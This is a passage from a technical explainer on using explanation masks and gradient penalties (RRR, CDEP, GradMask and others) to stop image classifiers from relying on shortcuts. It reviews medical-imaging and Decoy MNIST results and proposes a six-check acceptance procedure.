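
For the heart task, the masks were circles that excluded the edges of the image. For pneumonia, they were experts' boxes around the affected areas. Viviano and colleagues compared ordinary training with RRR and four other ways of discouraging the use of anything outside these regions:

- **Shuffled background** trains only on images whose outside pixels are in random order.
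- **ActDiff** penalizes differences between the network's internal representations of an image and its shuffled copy.
- **Adversarial training** makes those two representations hard for a second network to tell apart.
- **GradMask** penalizes input gradients as RRR does, but takes them from the difference between the two logits.

They measured attribution by its overlap with the expert region, calculated as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. The table gives test AUC and the overlap for integrated gradients, averaged over ten runs.

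| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Better overlap was associated with better AUC on the synthetic task but not on the medical tasks. ActDiff had the best AUC for pneumonia and the worst overlap, while GradMask raised the overlap slightly but left the network no better than guessing.

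These results are good evidence against judging a model by its attribution maps, but weaker evidence against masks. The hospital and the direction of the X-ray beam affect the whole image, so a network could still recognize them inside the expert region. In the synthetic task, where the shortcut was a separate box, the expected relationship appeared. Overlap is also an imperfect measure of good reasoning, because a network that relied on one small but genuine sign of pneumonia would score low.

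The comparison provides little evidence about RRR. Viviano and colleagues searched for λ between 0.0001 and 10 and selected 0.0001, the weakest penalty in that range, for both medical tasks. RRR's low AUC on the heart task may be due to its learning rate, which was less than a tenth of the ordinary network's.

Ying and colleagues found a similarly weak relationship. Across their networks on CLEVR-XAI, accuracy on ordinary test questions correlated at 0.863 with accuracy on shifted questions. Adding three measures of whether a network used the right regions gave 0.852, so they did not improve the prediction. Agreement between a network's explanation and the human scores was associated with correct answers, but only when the explanation also predicted how the network would respond to removing regions.

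### An acceptance procedure

The following six checks test whether the model has stopped using the shortcut and, separately, whether the masks were the reason. Each check should use several training runs.

1. **Decorrelated test set.** Run the final test on one, and choose λ on separate data of the same kind. The model fails if its worst-group accuracy is not clearly higher than that of ordinary training. Validation data with the original shortcut can't replace this check. When Viviano and colleagues used such data on the heart task, the shuffled-background network had the lowest validation AUC of all (0.93) and the highest test AUC (0.78).

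2. **Swapped shortcuts.** Exchange the shortcut between test images of different classes, leave everything else alone, and record the changes in the predictions and logits. The model fails if its outputs move towards the class that the new shortcut indicates by more than those of a network trained without the shortcut. If no such network exists, any consistent movement in that direction counts as failure. This check can expose a steep step that the gradients at the training points miss.

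3. **Shifted and random masks.** Retrain with the same number of masks of the same size, but move them so that they miss both the shortcut and the core features. Then repeat this with random masks, and tune λ for each control as carefully as for the real masks. The claim that the masks helped fails if the correct ones do not beat both controls by more than the variation between runs. They must also beat ordinary training, because wrong masks can do harm, as they did in VisFIS.

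4. **Matched weight decay.** Train ordinary networks with a range of weight decay strengths, using the same architecture, number of runs and validation data as for the penalty. The claim fails if the best of these networks does about as well as the penalized one.

5. **A different explanation method.** Measure attribution to the shortcut with a method that the training did not use. The result counts as failure if this attribution does not fall, or falls just as much with the wrong masks. Passing is weak evidence, given Viviano's results, and should never outweigh a failure on swapped shortcuts.

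6. **Accuracy on core features.** Test on examples without the shortcut and report each class separately. The model fails if it does worse than ordinary training by more than the application can tolerate, for example by missing more cancers. On ISIC, Ghitu and colleagues calculated how much the input gradients could vary near each image. RRR reduced this range from 0.42 to 0.0017 in the masked regions, but also from 0.45 to 0.002 in the core regions, so it had made the network insensitive to both.

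The two controls in the third check answer slightly different questions. Suppose training draws new random masks at every step and marks each pixel with probability q. The average RRR penalty for an example is then

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert A\odot\nabla_x s\rVert^2=\lambda q\,\lVert\nabla_x s\rVert^2$$

A uniform gradient penalty applies to every input feature, including the shortcut. If it works as well as the correct masks, nobody needs to draw masks, but the improvement may still depend on penalizing the shortcut. Training with masks that never cover the shortcut tests whether it does.

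### RRR and CDEP on Decoy MNIST

Friedrich's results on the digits are complete enough to work through most of the procedure.

| Check | RRR | CDEP |
|---|---|---|
| Decorrelated test set (ordinary training: 78.9%) | 98.8%, pass | 97.1%, pass |
| Swapped shortcuts | No result | No result |
| Shifted masks | 3.3 of 19.9 points, pass | 17.8 of 18.2 points, fail |
| Matched weight decay | No result | No result |
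| Different explanation method (LIME's WR score, ordinary training: 59.8%) | 32.1%, provisional pass | 37.9%, provisional pass |
| Core features (trained without squares: 98.8%) | 98.8%, pass | 97.1%, small loss |

For the shifted masks, the variation between runs gives an approximate margin of error. If the two sets of n runs have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

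$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{n}}$$

With five runs each, correct masks beat arbitrary ones by 16.6 points for RRR, with a standard error of 2.9. For CDEP, the difference is 0.4 points, with a standard error of 1.1. The correct masks could account for a point or two of CDEP's 18.2-point improvement, but not most of it.

The LIME results are provisional because there are no scores for networks trained with the wrong masks. RRR's 98.8% in the core-feature results is more convincing because the test images contain misleading squares.

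Training with empty masks partly controls for weight decay, because it removes RRR's penalty but leaves the other settings unchanged. Accuracy rose by only 1.0 point, so the existing weight decay cannot explain RRR's gain. Stronger weight decay might still have worked as well as RRR, as it apparently did for Ghitu and colleagues.

Although CDEP failed the check with shifted masks, its network's score of 97.1% on the decorrelated test set is strong evidence that the network mostly doesn't use the squares. Someone who needs only that network could reasonably accept it if it also passed the swap test. But the shifted-mask result gives no reason to make masks for the next dataset, or to expect that CDEP would remove a different shortcut because someone had marked it.
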